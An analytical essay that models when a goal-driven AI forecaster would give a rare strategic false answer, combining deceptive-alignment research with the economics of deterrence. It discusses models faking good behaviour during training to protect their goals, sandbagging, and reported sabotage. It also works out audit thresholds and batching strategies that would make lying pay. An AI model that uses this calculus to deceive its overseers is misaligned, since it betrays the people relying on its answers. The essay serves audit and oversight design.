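# Rare False Answers and Audits: When Dishonesty Pays for a Conditionally Honest AI Model

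## What it means for a model to be conditionally honest

A conditionally honest AI model answers truthfully only while truthfulness serves some other goal it has. Suppose a language model's goal is for the world to have more refined copper, and a trade ministry asks it 1,000 forecasting questions over a year, on topics such as rainfall, freight rates and by-elections. On 999 of them, the model gives its best estimate and is right. The remaining question is whether a proposed copper smelter would cover its costs. Everything the model has learned about the copper market suggests that it would not, but the model answers yes. The ministry then builds the smelter, which increases the supply of refined copper.

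The answer about the smelter is a defection, which is a false answer that the model gives because it serves its goal, even though it knows enough to answer correctly. The defection rate, written e, is the fraction of all outputs that are defections, so here e is one in 1,000. The other 999 answers were true, but they don't prove that the model is disposed to be truthful, because the copper goal explains all 1,000. Accurate answers about rainfall served that goal by keeping the ministry listening to the model until the smelter came up.

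The ministry's model has a copper goal in the sense that the amount of copper that would follow from an answer affects which answer it gives. This doesn't imply that the model has feelings. *The Case for Scientist AI*, an essay from the AI safety organisation LawZero, uses "care" in a similarly thin sense, where a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences influence the outputs in some way.

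### Errors that look like defections

A wrong answer about the smelter could have come about in several other ways, and most of them are more common.

A model that gives a false answer might be mistaken rather than dishonest. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, call a predictor honest if its outputs are calibrated, fair and non-strategic, meaning that they depend on the data and the model's starting assumptions, and never on the answer's effects. Such a predictor can still be wrong because it lacks data or computing power, or started from bad assumptions. Even when it is calibrated, one in ten of the claims it rates 90% likely should be false. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, also distinguishes error from deception, noting that many AI falsehoods are not deceptive because the AI did not know the relevant truth. He contrasts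 these with CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, which promised England support in the North Sea and then told Germany to move there because England believed the promise.

A model hallucinates when it fluently invents something false, such as a citation to a report that does not exist. Usually the model has no better answer to give. Sometimes it has the right answer and produces it when the user words the question differently. Even then, the invented citation counts as defection only if it advances a goal the model is pursuing.

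A planted backdoor is harder to tell apart from conditional honesty. Someone has deliberately trained the model to give a particular false answer whenever a certain cue appears. The model may well have the knowledge to answer correctly, but the false answer serves the goal of whoever planted the backdoor. Because the model doesn't weigh gains or risks, its response to the cue would stay the same if the ministry checked ten times as many answers, whereas a conditionally honest model that takes account of the risk of exposure might switch to the truth.

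Deliberate underperformance on tests is the behavior closest to conditional honesty. *Position: Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) divides deception aimed at developers into training subversion, evaluation gaming and control evasion, and underperformance fits under evaluation gaming. A model that fails a test on purpose knows the right answers and benefits from giving wrong ones, so each wrong answer is a defection by the strict definition. But the errors occur in different places. An underperforming model hides an ability, so its errors are concentrated in tests of that ability, while the ministry's model has strong reason to appear as accurate as it can wherever someone is likely to check.

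So an official who discovers that the smelter forecast was false has found only an error. To call it a defection, the official would also have to show that the model had the knowledge to answer correctly and that the false answer served its goal. The official can't establish either from the forecast alone.

### Accuracy as a means to another goal

It may seem odd that a model with a goal about copper would forecast rainfall well, since copper has nothing to do with rainfall. The standard explanation comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and his co-authors described and named deceptive alignment.

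Training scores a model's predictions and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, wherever the predictions score badly. Suppose that partway through training the model acquires the goal of maximising copper, next year as well as today. Suppose also that it has learned enough about its own situation to represent the fact that bad scores change its weights. A changed model might pursue something else, and then there would be less copper. For the time being, therefore, accurate forecasts lead to the most copper, whatever the question is about. Much the same holds after training, when officials take the place of the training algorithm, because a ministry keeps a forecaster that is usually right and retrains or replaces one that is not.

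Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) reach this point by elimination in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argue that an agent with some goal other than prediction either loses some accuracy on a prediction task by pursuing that goal, or predicts well in order to remain in the training process.

The 2019 paper gives an example in which a robot on a three-by-three grid performs a task five times. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many of the five runs as possible. Training can alter the robot only after each of the first two runs. If the robot goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal with A, and it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can visit B in the last three. A robot that maximizes its visits to B therefore goes to A throughout training.

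If the robot cannot tell which run it is in, it goes to B with the same probability p every time. With the payoffs just described, the expected number of visits to B is 5p − 7p² + 3p³, which is largest at p = 5/9, or about 0.56. (*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives roughly 0.61, which the stated payoffs do not quite reproduce.) With either figure, the robot does best by sometimes going to B, so uncertainty about when training ends is not enough to keep it at A.

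The argument depends on some demanding conditions. The model's goal must survive changes to its weights; otherwise the model has nothing to protect and pursues copper openly from the start. The model must also represent that something is selecting it for accurate prediction, or it has no reason to give up copper now for copper later. Finally, it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point, because it gains nothing by waiting forever. For a model already in use, one sufficiently valuable question can replace this last condition, provided the odds of getting caught are below a break-even value. The paper uses "defection" for the general switch from the trained objective to the model's own, which is broader than a single false answer.

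Even a perfect forecasting record would not show whether the forecaster had only predicted events or had helped cause them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast Brazil's World Cup result. He can predict a defeat and then throw the game to make his forecast correct.

### The dispute over how likely such models are

Carlsmith has estimated the probability of a closely related kind of model, the schemer, which performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He gives about a 25% chance that scheming accounts for a substantial part of the good performance of a model that is goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its own situation, and put through standard training on long real-world tasks. He says openly that this is a gut estimate. It does not apply directly to conditional honesty, which requires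 less than scheming does, because the copper model need not want power, only something it would lose if it were exposed.

He is most persuaded by a counting argument. A goal of more copper, more staples or more happiness over all time would motivate the same good behaviour in training, provided that behaving well helps achieve the goal later. Far fewer goals produce good behaviour directly. If training stops at the first goal that scores well, it seems that it could easily stop at one of the indirect goals.

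Carlsmith also gives several of the best reasons for doubt. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every honest one, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would cancel the imbalance, so long as training pushes against schemers at all. It may well do so, because a schemer has to use computation to work out that good behaviour serves its goal. In his toy calculation, ten steps of such reasoning use about 0.1% of the serial steps in a 1,000-layer network, while representing a concept like honesty takes at most a millionth of the network's parameters, so scheming uses a larger share of the network's resources than a simpler goal saves.

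He also doubts that a goal would survive training intact. A man who planned to stack bricks in the desert for a million years and give his wages to charity might well end up caring about bricks if a machine constantly rewired his brain to make him a better stacker.

Other sceptics argue that ordinary training has no way to produce such a model. Gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, makes small changes that improve performance on the training examples. A slightly longer-term goal improves nothing unless the model already represents its own training, and representing its own training helps little unless the model already has a long-term goal to protect. Since neither change helps much by itself, gradient descent does not favour either one. Besides, a language model trained on much of the internet already has a decent representation of "follow the instruction" before fine-tuning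 begins. Getting the model to act on that representation takes a much smaller change than building a separate goal and the reasoning that leads from it back to good behaviour.

Carlsmith answers that each piece can develop before the others are in place. He expects models that do real tasks on the live internet to learn about their own situation because that knowledge helps with the tasks. Models' goals may have no time limit by default, and developers have commercial reasons to train for long-range aims, such as a company's profits over the next year. He is wary of the claim that gradient descent could never build a schemer in small steps, and compares it to the old claim that eyes could not evolve.

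Hubinger and colleagues consider models whose only task is prediction the easiest case they know of for getting a model to adopt the intended goal, because that goal is so simple. Nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in modelling the world, which an honest predictor and a deceptive one both have to do. Encoding an instruction to predict well adds very little complexity. "Satisfy human preferences", by comparison, is complicated even for a model that understands the world perfectly, so a simple goal such as maximizing copper has a real advantage over it. Training on plain text also gives a model little use for knowledge of its own situation, and no direct reward for long-term planning.

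Hubinger and colleagues then qualify this. A predictor also has to encode how its data came about, which they call the camera through which the model sees the world, and a deceptive model might get by with a simpler camera. Because people plan, a model needs planning machinery to predict them. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards whole answers for the reactions they get, could lead the model to use that machinery for its own purposes.

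That qualification matters in practice. The sceptics seem to have the stronger argument about a system that has only learned to predict text, but the ministry in the example would more likely consult an assistant that has gone through reinforcement learning from human ratings. Bengio and colleagues hold that this training makes the problem worse because it explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who rate them.

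They propose training a predictor without any signal that depends on the effects of its predictions. They prove that such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor, given assumptions about the training and about how rare dangerous predictors are to begin with. The rarity assumption rests on the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated deviations from the honest answer. A false forecast about one smelter requires only one, so this part of the argument gives the ministry little reassurance, though removing any reward for consequences would still help.

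LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* counts among the warning signs of recent years cases in which a model complied with new rules only to avoid repercussions. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and mislabelled data. These cases make it hard to maintain that models never act against the people they work for, but they do not amount to evidence of a stable goal that underlies thousands of good answers and shows in one bad one.

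### What an audit does to the model

An audit is a check of one output by a trusted person, tool or procedure. In the example, the ministry might hire an independent economist to redo the smelter forecast. A few quantities describe the situation:

- The audit rate, a, is the probability that a given output is audited.
- The detection odds, d, are the probability that an audit of a defection exposes it. The economist may make the same wrong forecast, or may put the model's answer down to an honest mistake.
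- The catch probability, q, is the probability that a given defection is both audited and exposed, so q = a × d. If the ministry audits 5% of answers and an audit exposes half the defections it meets, q is 2.5%.
- The gain, G, is what a successful defection is worth to the model by the measure of its own goal, here tonnes of copper.
- The loss, L, is what being caught costs the model by the same measure, for instance the copper it can no longer bring about once the ministry has retrained it.

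An audit can also wrongly mark an honest answer as a defection, most obviously when the answer contains an honest mistake. The probability of this is the false-alarm rate, f. The ministry chooses a and can raise d by hiring better economists, but it can only estimate G and L, because both depend on a goal it cannot see.

One way an audit can reduce defections is by deterrence. If the model takes the chance of exposure, q, into account, a high enough q makes the honest answer worth more to it than the false one, and it answers honestly even on questions that nobody ends up checking. Deterrence depends on the model's own estimate of q. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) analyses an agent that must choose between an honest action and a deceptive one that might end in catastrophe. The agent understands the reward and the cost but misjudges the risk, and because its picture of the risk cannot represent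 the true danger, deception can persist as the rational choice. Similarly, heavy auditing by a ministry will not deter a model whose estimate of q stays low.

The other way is correction by training. Some models give false answers that serve a goal without representing audits or penalties at all, so threats can't deter them. The ministry can still use the exposed answers in training to change the weights and weaken the tendency. This works whatever the model expects, but the ministry has to catch actual defections, and when these are rare, each catch takes many audits. At the ministry's rate of one defection in 1,000, a million outputs contain 1,000 defections. With a at 5% and d at one half, the ministry performs 50,000 audits, which cover about 50 defections and expose about 25. That is not much to train on, especially as gradient descent changes the weights only slightly for any single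 mistake.

Correction can also go wrong on a model that does reason about exposure. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that an update made after a defection may not bring the model's goal closer to the intended one, and might instead improve its planning until it stops making detectable mistakes. The ministry would then see fewer exposed defections and could easily mistake this for success. To interpret the decline correctly, it would need to know whether q had changed the model's choices, training had changed its goal, or d had dropped.

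Hubinger and colleagues consider reliance on spot checks "highly fraught", partly because a deceptive model can always gamble that nobody will check a particular answer. They would rather prevent such models from arising. AI control researchers study what scarce trusted checks can guarantee if prevention has failed and a model works against its overseers.

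## When a single false answer pays

To deter the false smelter forecast, the ministry has to make exposure likely enough that the model does better by telling the truth. We can calculate the required probability for a single answer. If the honest answer counts as zero, G and L measure how much better or worse off the model is than if it had told the truth.

Suppose the economist rechecks the forecast a year after the ministry has built the smelter. The copper is already flowing, and exposure does nothing to stop it. The model has its gain for certain and loses L with probability q, so the false answer is worth G − qL to it. Defection pays when

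q < G/L.

Now suppose the economist rechecks the forecast before the ministry signs the building contract. If the check exposes the false answer, nobody builds the smelter, and the model loses L without gaining anything. The false answer is worth (1 − q)G − qL, and defection pays when

q < G/(G + L).

The right-hand side of each condition is the break-even catch probability. If q is higher than that, the honest answer is worth more.

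Suppose the model would lose 20 times this smelter's copper output if it were exposed. The break-even value of q is then 1/20, or 5%, for a check after use and 1/21, or 4.8%, for a check before use. The audit rate has to be higher than q because an audit does not always expose a defection. If it does so only one time in four (d = 0.25), the ministry has to audit 20% of answers in the first case and 19% in the second, which is 200 or about 190 of the year's 1,000 answers.

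With G = 10 and L = 1, the break-even value for a check after use is 10, which is higher than any probability can be. The model would defect even if it were certain of exposure, because it would keep the gain of 10 and lose only 1. For a check before use, the break-even value is 10/11, or about 91%, which is demanding but possible.

G is the gain over what honesty would have brought, which can be much less than the full value of the outcome. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example in which acceptance by a lender is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught with a fake is worth −1. The applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. Getting caught lowers the applicant's outcome by 2, from 1 to −1, so a 5% chance of detection adds an expected loss of only 0.1,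 and the applicant fakes. At 40% the expected loss is 0.8, and the applicant earns the credential. The break-even chance is 20%. It would be 40% if the applicant had no honest way to qualify, because the alternative to faking would then be rejection. Similarly, the ministry's model has less to gain from lying about one smelter if honest forecasts already lead the ministry to build others.

### What checking before use buys

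Checking answers before they are used has the same effect on the model's choice as adding G to its loss. When L is 20 times G, this makes little difference, saving the ministry about ten audits a year. But when G is larger than L, deterrence is possible only if answers are checked before use.

Checking answers before use instead of after helps more when the auditor is strong. Even if the ministry audits every answer, q can't exceed d, so d limits the size of the gain that audits can deter. The limit is d × L for checks after use and L × d/(1 − d) for checks before use. With L = 20, moving the checks before use raises the limit from 5 to about 6.7 for a weak auditor (d = 0.25) and from 18 to 180 for a strong one (d = 0.9).

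The same limit applies when G = 10 and L = 1. To reach a q of 91%, an auditor must expose at least 91% of the defections they check, and an auditor who exposes exactly 91% must check every answer. Even if the economist with d = 0.25 checked every answer before use, a false answer would still be worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 1 = 7.25 to the model.

Many real cases fall between the two forms, because exposure cancels part of the gain. If it cancels a share r, the break-even value is G/(L + rG). Suppose the ministry discovers the false forecast halfway through the smelter's working life and shuts it down, so that r = 0.5. With G = 10 and L = 1, the break-even value is 10/6, which is still above 1, the highest possible probability. The ministry would have to cancel at least 90% of the gain before any catch probability could deter the model.

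Checking answers before they are used also prevents the harm from each defection the check exposes, even when the model ignores the possibility of audits. But it delays every audited answer. The ministry can wait for a second opinion on a smelter, which takes years to plan, but it may not be able to wait for one on a freight rate it needs the same afternoon.

### Becker's offenders and the tax office

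Economists have long used the first condition to explain crime. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, trace the analysis of deterrence to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and say that it then received little attention until Gary Becker revived it.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment converted into money, and U the value the person puts on each amount. In this formula, a convicted offender keeps Y but loses f. If U equals the amount of money, this reduces to Y − pf, which has the same form as G − qL.

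Becker concluded that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, even though their basic motivation is the same. The ministry's model fits this description, since the same copper goal produces both the 999 true answers and the false one.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this approach to tax reports in 1972. A tax report resembles an AI model's answer more closely than a burglary does, because it is a statement whose truth the taxpayer knows and the tax office usually doesn't. *An Evasive Topic*, a later review of the theory of tax evasion, describes their taxpayer as someone who maximises expected utility and dislikes risk. The taxpayer decides how much income to declare without knowing whether the office will investigate. The office taxes the declared income at the ordinary rate and, if it investigates, charges a higher penalty rate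 on whatever the taxpayer hid. Hiding some income pays when the probability of investigation times the penalty rate is less than the ordinary rate.

Suppose the ordinary rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. Hiding £1 saves 30p, and an investigation takes back that 30p and charges another 30p. G and L are therefore equal, and hiding income pays if the chance of investigation is below one half. This is the second condition's threshold, G/(G + L), even though the investigation may come years after the report. The date of an audit matters less than whether exposure can undo the gain. A tax office can recover money, but the ministry can't easily undo the effects of copper that manufacturers have already put into wiring.

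In the basic theory of fines, Polinsky and Shavell recommend a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that people commit a harmful act only when they gain more from it than others lose. When detection is costly, they recommend slightly less deterrence, because the extra offenders this allows gain almost as much as the harm they cause. The ministry, by contrast, has no reason to allow a lie just because the model gains enough from it, so it needs L to be at least G/q, whatever the harm. This makes its task harder in one respect, because it has to estimate a gain that depends on a hidden goal, while a court can observe the harm.

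*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's calculation to language models. In the simplest version of its game, one model answers and another decides whether to audit. The answering model gets a reward if its answer passes and a punishment if an audit finds it misaligned. It also gets extra utility from misaligning, which it keeps whether or not an audit catches it. The "deterrence margin" is the audit probability times the difference between reward and punishment, minus that extra utility. The margin is zero when the audit probability equals the extra utility divided by the difference, which is G/L again, with perfect audits. If the extra utility exceeds the difference, even auditing every answer does not deter misalignment.

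### Rare large penalties and frequent small ones

In G − qL, the catch probability and the loss appear only as a product, so with G = 1, a 5% chance of losing 20 deters as well as a 0.5% chance of losing 200. Since every audit costs money and a harsher penalty may cost the overseer little, large penalties and few audits are better in theory. With d = 0.25, raising L from 20 to 200 would let the ministry cut its audits from 200 a year to 20. Lowering L to 2 would raise the break-even catch probability to 50%, which the auditor can't reach at that d even by checking everything.

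Becker took this reasoning to its limit and argued that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society does best by making the probability of conviction almost zero and raising the punishment to match. Polinsky and Shavell reach the same result for fines. If the fine is below the maximum, society can raise it, reduce detection in proportion and spend less on enforcement. The penalty must have some maximum, or detection would shrink towards zero, and for an AI model that maximum is whatever it has to lose.

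Risk aversion changes the trade-off between q and L. A risk-averse model prefers a certain amount of copper to a gamble with the same average, so a small chance of a large loss deters it more than the average suggests. Suppose honesty would leave the model with 24 smelters' worth of copper, a defection adds 1, and exposure comes after use. If the model values copper by the square root of the amount, the break-even q falls from 5% to about 3.7% for a loss of 20, but only from 50% to about 49.5% for a loss of 2. Risk aversion therefore strengthens the case for rare, heavy penalties.

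A taste for risk has the opposite effect. If the same model values copper by the square of the amount, a loss of 20 requires a catch probability of about 8.2%. Becker showed that offenders who like risk respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to an equal percentage change in the punishment. He took the common view that certainty deters better than severity as a sign that offenders like risk.

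The ministry can't tell from past answers what attitude its model has to risk. A model that values every tonne of copper equally is indifferent to risk. One that needs a certain amount and has little use for more is risk-averse once it is close to that amount. A model that cares only about passing some very high total, and can't get there honestly, has good reason to gamble, and a heavy penalty does little to deter it.

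In law, risk aversion can be a reason for milder fines. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a high fine exposes risk-averse offenders to a risk that makes them worse off, and their theory counts that harm as a loss of social welfare. This argument doesn't apply to a ministry that gives no weight to the model's copper goal, but their point about long prison sentences still does. People who discount the future care less about the later years of a sentence, so the state can't double the sentence, halve the chance of detection and deter them equally. If the ministry's model discounts later copper, a loss spread over decades deters it less than an immediate loss of the same tonnage.

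Making every penalty as large as possible also removes the model's reason to keep its lies small. Legal economists call such a reason marginal deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell's examples include a kidnapper deciding whether to kill the victim as well. If the ministry retrains the model for any exposed falsehood, a model that has already decided to risk one faces no greater penalty for choosing the most damaging lie available.

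### When honest answers get punished

So far an honest answer has carried no risk. But the economist may also disagree with an honest forecast and report it as a defection. If the ministry punishes the model in both cases, an honest answer costs it a × f × L on average. A false answer checked after use is worth G − adL. Honesty is at least as good when

a(d − f)L ≥ G.

Punishment deters false answers only to the extent that it falls on them more often than on honest ones. Polinsky and Shavell give the same condition for courts that sometimes acquit the guilty and convict the innocent, and credit Ivan Png with the point that both errors weaken deterrence. If the check comes before the answer is used, and the model loses only L from a false alarm, the condition becomes a[d(G + L) − fL] ≥ G. With G = 1, L = 20 and d = 0.25, deterrence requires the following audit rates.

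| False-alarm rate (f) | Audit rate, check after use | Audit rate, check before use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 25% | 24% |
| 10% | 33% | 31% |
| 15% | 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 25% | none is enough | none is enough |

When the check comes after an answer is used, an auditor who flags a quarter of false answers and a quarter of honest ones gives the model no reason to be honest. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it makes both choices worse by the same amount. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, deterrence is still possible, but the ministry would punish 7.5% of honest answers. A model that expects to be retrained soon whatever it answers also has less to lose, so L would probably fall below 20.

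By this formula, the ministry gains as much from cutting f by five points as from raising d by five. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as the standard result in the economics of law enforcement, where convicting an innocent person weakens deterrence just as acquitting a guilty one does. Lando (2004) questions this effect in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* In the ministry's case, the effect depends on where the false alarms occur. A false alarm about rainfall hurts the model equally whether or not it lied about the smelter, so it doesn't affect the model's choice between lying and honesty. That choice is affected only by the chance that the economist would reject an honest smelter forecast. The ministry should therefore measure f on similarly difficult forecasts, where honest mistakes are common and the auditor is most likely to misjudge them. An average over all 1,000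 questions could greatly understate f for these forecasts.

False alarms also mean that an overseer can audit too much. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, accuracy peaks at the audit level that just deters faking, provided that deterrence prevents more errors than the false alarms cause. Beyond that level, nobody is left to deter, so further audits can only flag honest people. At very high levels, honest people stop applying. The ministry has a reason to audit somewhat above the break-even rate, because it doesn't know G and L exactly, but it loses good answers if it goes far above that rate.

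In the same model, rare, heavy penalties have a drawback because some accusations are false. A firm that bears none of the harm of false accusations chooses the harshest permitted penalty and little detection. A planner who counts that harm, and who assumes that doubling a penalty more than doubles the harm, chooses a milder penalty and more detection. In the worked case, the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on how tempting the fake is, so when the temptation is stronger, the planner increases detection and keeps the penalty the same. The ministry is closer to the planner, since it loses a good forecaster each time it retrains an honest one.

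### What the calculation takes for granted

The break-even condition assumes that the model compares all outcomes on one scale and knows a and d, and that G and L are fixed. Any of these assumptions could be false for a language model.

A model might be reluctant to lie for reasons other than the consequences. A mild reluctance has the same effect as lowering G, so the ministry can deter lying with fewer audits. If the reluctance is absolute, the ministry needs no audits for deterrence. A model might also give false answers without weighing anything, in which case raising q won't deter it. Becker said that his approach assumes neither perfect knowledge nor lightning-fast calculation. That is a fair defence of the general prediction that offences become rarer as conviction becomes more likely, but an exact threshold such as 5% requires a model that actually makes the comparison.

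During training, the formula can apply even to a model that doesn't compare the rewards for honest and false answers. Agarwal and colleagues call a model "incentivized" towards a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. If their deterrence margin is positive, honest answers earn more reward on average, and training pushes the model towards them. But such a model has to experience the audits and penalties in training, whereas a model that reasons about exposure can respond to an audit it only expects.

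If the model doesn't know a and d, its choice depends on its own estimate of q. Suppose the true value is 10%, the model believes it is 3%, and G = 1 and L = 20 with checks after use. The model expects to gain 0.4 from a false answer, so it gives one, although at the true value it loses 1 on average. Deterrence fails here because the model underestimates q. If the true value is 3% and the model believes it is 10%, it stays honest, although a false answer would have gained it 0.4 on average. A risk-neutral model acts on its average estimate of q, so uncertainty alone doesn't change its choice. If it thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely, it behaves as if q were 6%.

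Ebrahimi and Franceschetti compare announced audits with concealed ones, assuming that people never overestimate a hidden audit rate. Hiding the rate can then only weaken deterrence for the same expected cost, unless people's beliefs are linked or they particularly dislike unknown odds. So if a ministry's model underestimates how often it is audited, the ministry does better to publish the rate, as long as the model has reason to believe the figure.

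The last assumption fails most obviously because some lies are worth more than others. It can also fail through L, because one punishment may have to cover several defections. If q is 6%, a single false answer checked after use is worth 1 − 0.06 × 20 = −0.2, so the model does better to answer honestly. But suppose the ministry acts on its audits only at the end of the year and can retrain the model only once. Ten false answers then gain the model 10. The chance that at least one is caught is about 46%, so the expected loss is about 9.2, and the model does better to give all ten than to answer honestly. If the ministry acts on each exposure as soon as it happens, the model risks the full loss with every false answer, and a 6% chance of being caught is again enough to deter it.

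## Why the remaining false answers are rare and fall on important questions

The ministry asks its model 1,000 questions a year, and the model has much more to gain from lying about some than about others. Suppose the ministry picks answers to audit at random, so that q is the same for every question, and exposure costs the model the same L whichever answer it lied about. If the checks come after use, the break-even condition for a single answer becomes a rule for the whole year. The model defects only on questions where

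G > qL.

With q = 1% and L = 1,000, the threshold is 10. If a false answer about freight rates would gain the model 2 and one about the smelter would gain it 50, the model lies only about the smelter. Checking answers before use would raise the threshold to about 10.1, a difference small enough to ignore when q is this low.

The model lies rarely because few questions are worth the risk, so it doesn't have to prefer rare lies or ration them. How few depends on how the gains vary. Suppose, for example, that every false answer would gain the model at least 1, and that the share of outputs with a gain above g is 1/g². The defection rate e is then 25% with a threshold of 2, 1% with a threshold of 10, and 0.01% with a threshold of 100.

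The remaining false answers are rare only if the stakes differ between questions. If every false answer gained the model 2, a threshold of 10 would deter all of them and a threshold of 1.9 would deter none.

The ministry can also use the rule to infer something about the goal it can't see. If an audit exposes a lie when the threshold is 10, the model presumably valued that lie at more than 10. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use similar reasoning to compare two settings in which people have the same amount to gain from faking. If people fake in the first setting but not in the second, the chance of an audit times the loss must be less than the gain in the first and at least equal to it in the second. If audits are equally likely in both, the loss must be larger in the second.

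### Counting defections and weighing them

If the ministry doubles q to 2%, the threshold rises to 20 and the defection rate falls from 1% to 0.25%. But the model stops telling only its least valuable lies, those with gains between 10 and 20, and still tells those worth more than 20.

| Catch probability (q) | Threshold | Defection rate (e) | Average gain per defection | Total gain per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
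| 1% | 10 | 1% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 20 | 0.25% | 40 | 0.1 |
| 4% | 40 | 0.0625% | 80 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.01% | 200 | 0.02 |

The last column is the defection rate times the average gain. It only halves when q doubles, so counting defections overstates what the extra audits achieve. Raising q from 1% to 10% makes defections 100 times rarer but reduces the total gain only tenfold.

The exact figures depend on how common very large gains are. Suppose the share of outputs with a gain above g were e⁻ᵍ (where e is about 2.718), so that very large gains hardly ever occurred. Doubling a threshold that lets through 1% of outputs would then make defections 100 times rarer and reduce the total gain about 55-fold. The number of defections would still fall faster than the total gain, because higher thresholds remove the smallest gains first, but the audits would achieve far more. The ministry can't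 easily find out which case it is in, because the cases differ on questions that almost never come up.

The model's gain from a false answer is also not the same as the harm to the ministry. A smelter that loses money for 30 years may cost the ministry a great deal but add only modestly to the world's copper. Doubling q halves the harm if harm rises in proportion to gain, but reduces it by less than half if the false answers with the largest gains do disproportionate harm.

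A single lying rate can also combine different kinds of lie, even though only a knowing lie told for gain resembles a defection. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in group games where each model publicly promised a move and could then make a different one. Some broken promises benefited everyone, some helped the others at the model's expense, and some seemed to come from reasoning errors that harmed the group. Most of the models usually broke promises without recognising it.

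### When the model stands to lose its future

So far L has been a fixed number. For a model in use, the obvious thing to lose is its place. Suppose the ministry permanently withdraws the model as soon as an audit exposes a defection, and the model can do nothing for its goal after that. Call each question a round, and let V be the value to the model of being in use at the start of a round. Then

V = h + cV + E[max(0, G − qcV)].

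The first term, h, is the value to the model of one honest round, such as the copper produced because a good forecast helps the ministry plan its mines. The second term, cV, is the value of still being in use next round. The discount factor c is slightly below 1, either because later copper is worth less to the model or because the ministry might replace the model for unrelated reasons.

The last term is the model's average gain from having the option to lie. A lie gains the model G but loses it cV with probability q, so on average it adds G − qcV. The model lies only when that amount is positive, and otherwise the option adds zero. E is the average over all the questions that might come up. The threshold that G must exceed is now qcV, which has the same form as qL.

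V appears on both sides because the future the model risks losing includes its future chances to lie. With the 1/g² stakes, the average in the last term is 1 divided by the threshold (for thresholds of at least 1), so the equation becomes a quadratic in V. If h = 1 and c = 0.999, then at q = 1%, V is about 1,092, the threshold is 10.9 and the defection rate is about 0.84%. At q = 2%, V is about 1,048, the threshold is 20.9 and the defection rate is about 0.23%.

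A model that never lied would have a V of 1,000. At q = 1%, V is 92 higher because the model expects to gain from later lies, which gives it a further reason to avoid exposure now. Doubling q cuts this extra value to 48, so the threshold slightly less than doubles.

The ministry can also deter lies by making honest rounds worth more to the model. Doubling h to 2 reduces the defection rate from 0.84% to about 0.24%, nearly as much as doubling q does. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed a similar remedy for corrupt officials, combining monitoring with wages high enough to make honest work worth keeping. The ministry can't raise h as easily as an official's wages unless it knows what the model wants.

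Deterrence depends heavily on how long the model expects to last. The future is worth about 1,000 honest rounds at c = 0.999, but only about 100 at c = 0.99. With q still at 1%, this reduction lowers the threshold to 1.6, and the model lies on about 39% of questions. The ministry would need to raise q to about 10% to restore the original threshold.

*When Should Governments Reveal Criminal Histories?* (Simundza, 2016) finds the same effect in a model of crime. Each period, every citizen gets an opportunity for crime, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and takes it if the value exceeds a cutoff. In the benchmark, the police catch 10% of first-time offenders and the penalty is 4, so the expected penalty contributes 0.40 to the cutoff. The rest comes from the risk of a public record, which brings lower wages and closer attention from the police. For people with clean records, this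 risk raises the cutoff to 0.65 when citizens have a 95% chance of surviving to the next period, but only to 0.50 when the chance is 85%. They therefore offend in 50% of periods instead of 35%.

He also compares revealing a conviction immediately with revealing it only after the second one. Waiting lowers the benchmark cutoff for people with no convictions to 0.57 but raises it to 0.92 for people with one, because they still have a good name and are close to losing it. The overall crime rate falls from 32% to 29%. This result requires long lives and close monitoring of people with one conviction. If the chance of catching them drops from 17.5% to 14%, waiting produces a crime rate of 36%, which is higher than under immediate disclosure. So a ministry that gives its model one warning before withdrawing it doesn't necessarily weaken deterrence, but it has to audit the model more closely after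 the warning.

### Why repeated risk may not stop the model

Suppose the ministry audits 1% of outputs and catches 80% of the defections among them. Then q is 0.8%, and a single defection goes undetected 99.2% of the time. The chance that 100 defections all go undetected is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%, so a model that lies 100 times is more likely than not to get caught.

The lies can still be worth telling by the model's standards. Suppose the model gains 16 from each lie, loses 1,000 if it is exposed, and stops lying after the first exposure. On average it tells about 69 of the 100 lies and gains about 1,100 from them, while its expected loss from the 55% chance of exposure is about 550. Escaping exposure 50 times also doesn't make the next lie riskier, because the risk from the earlier lies has passed.

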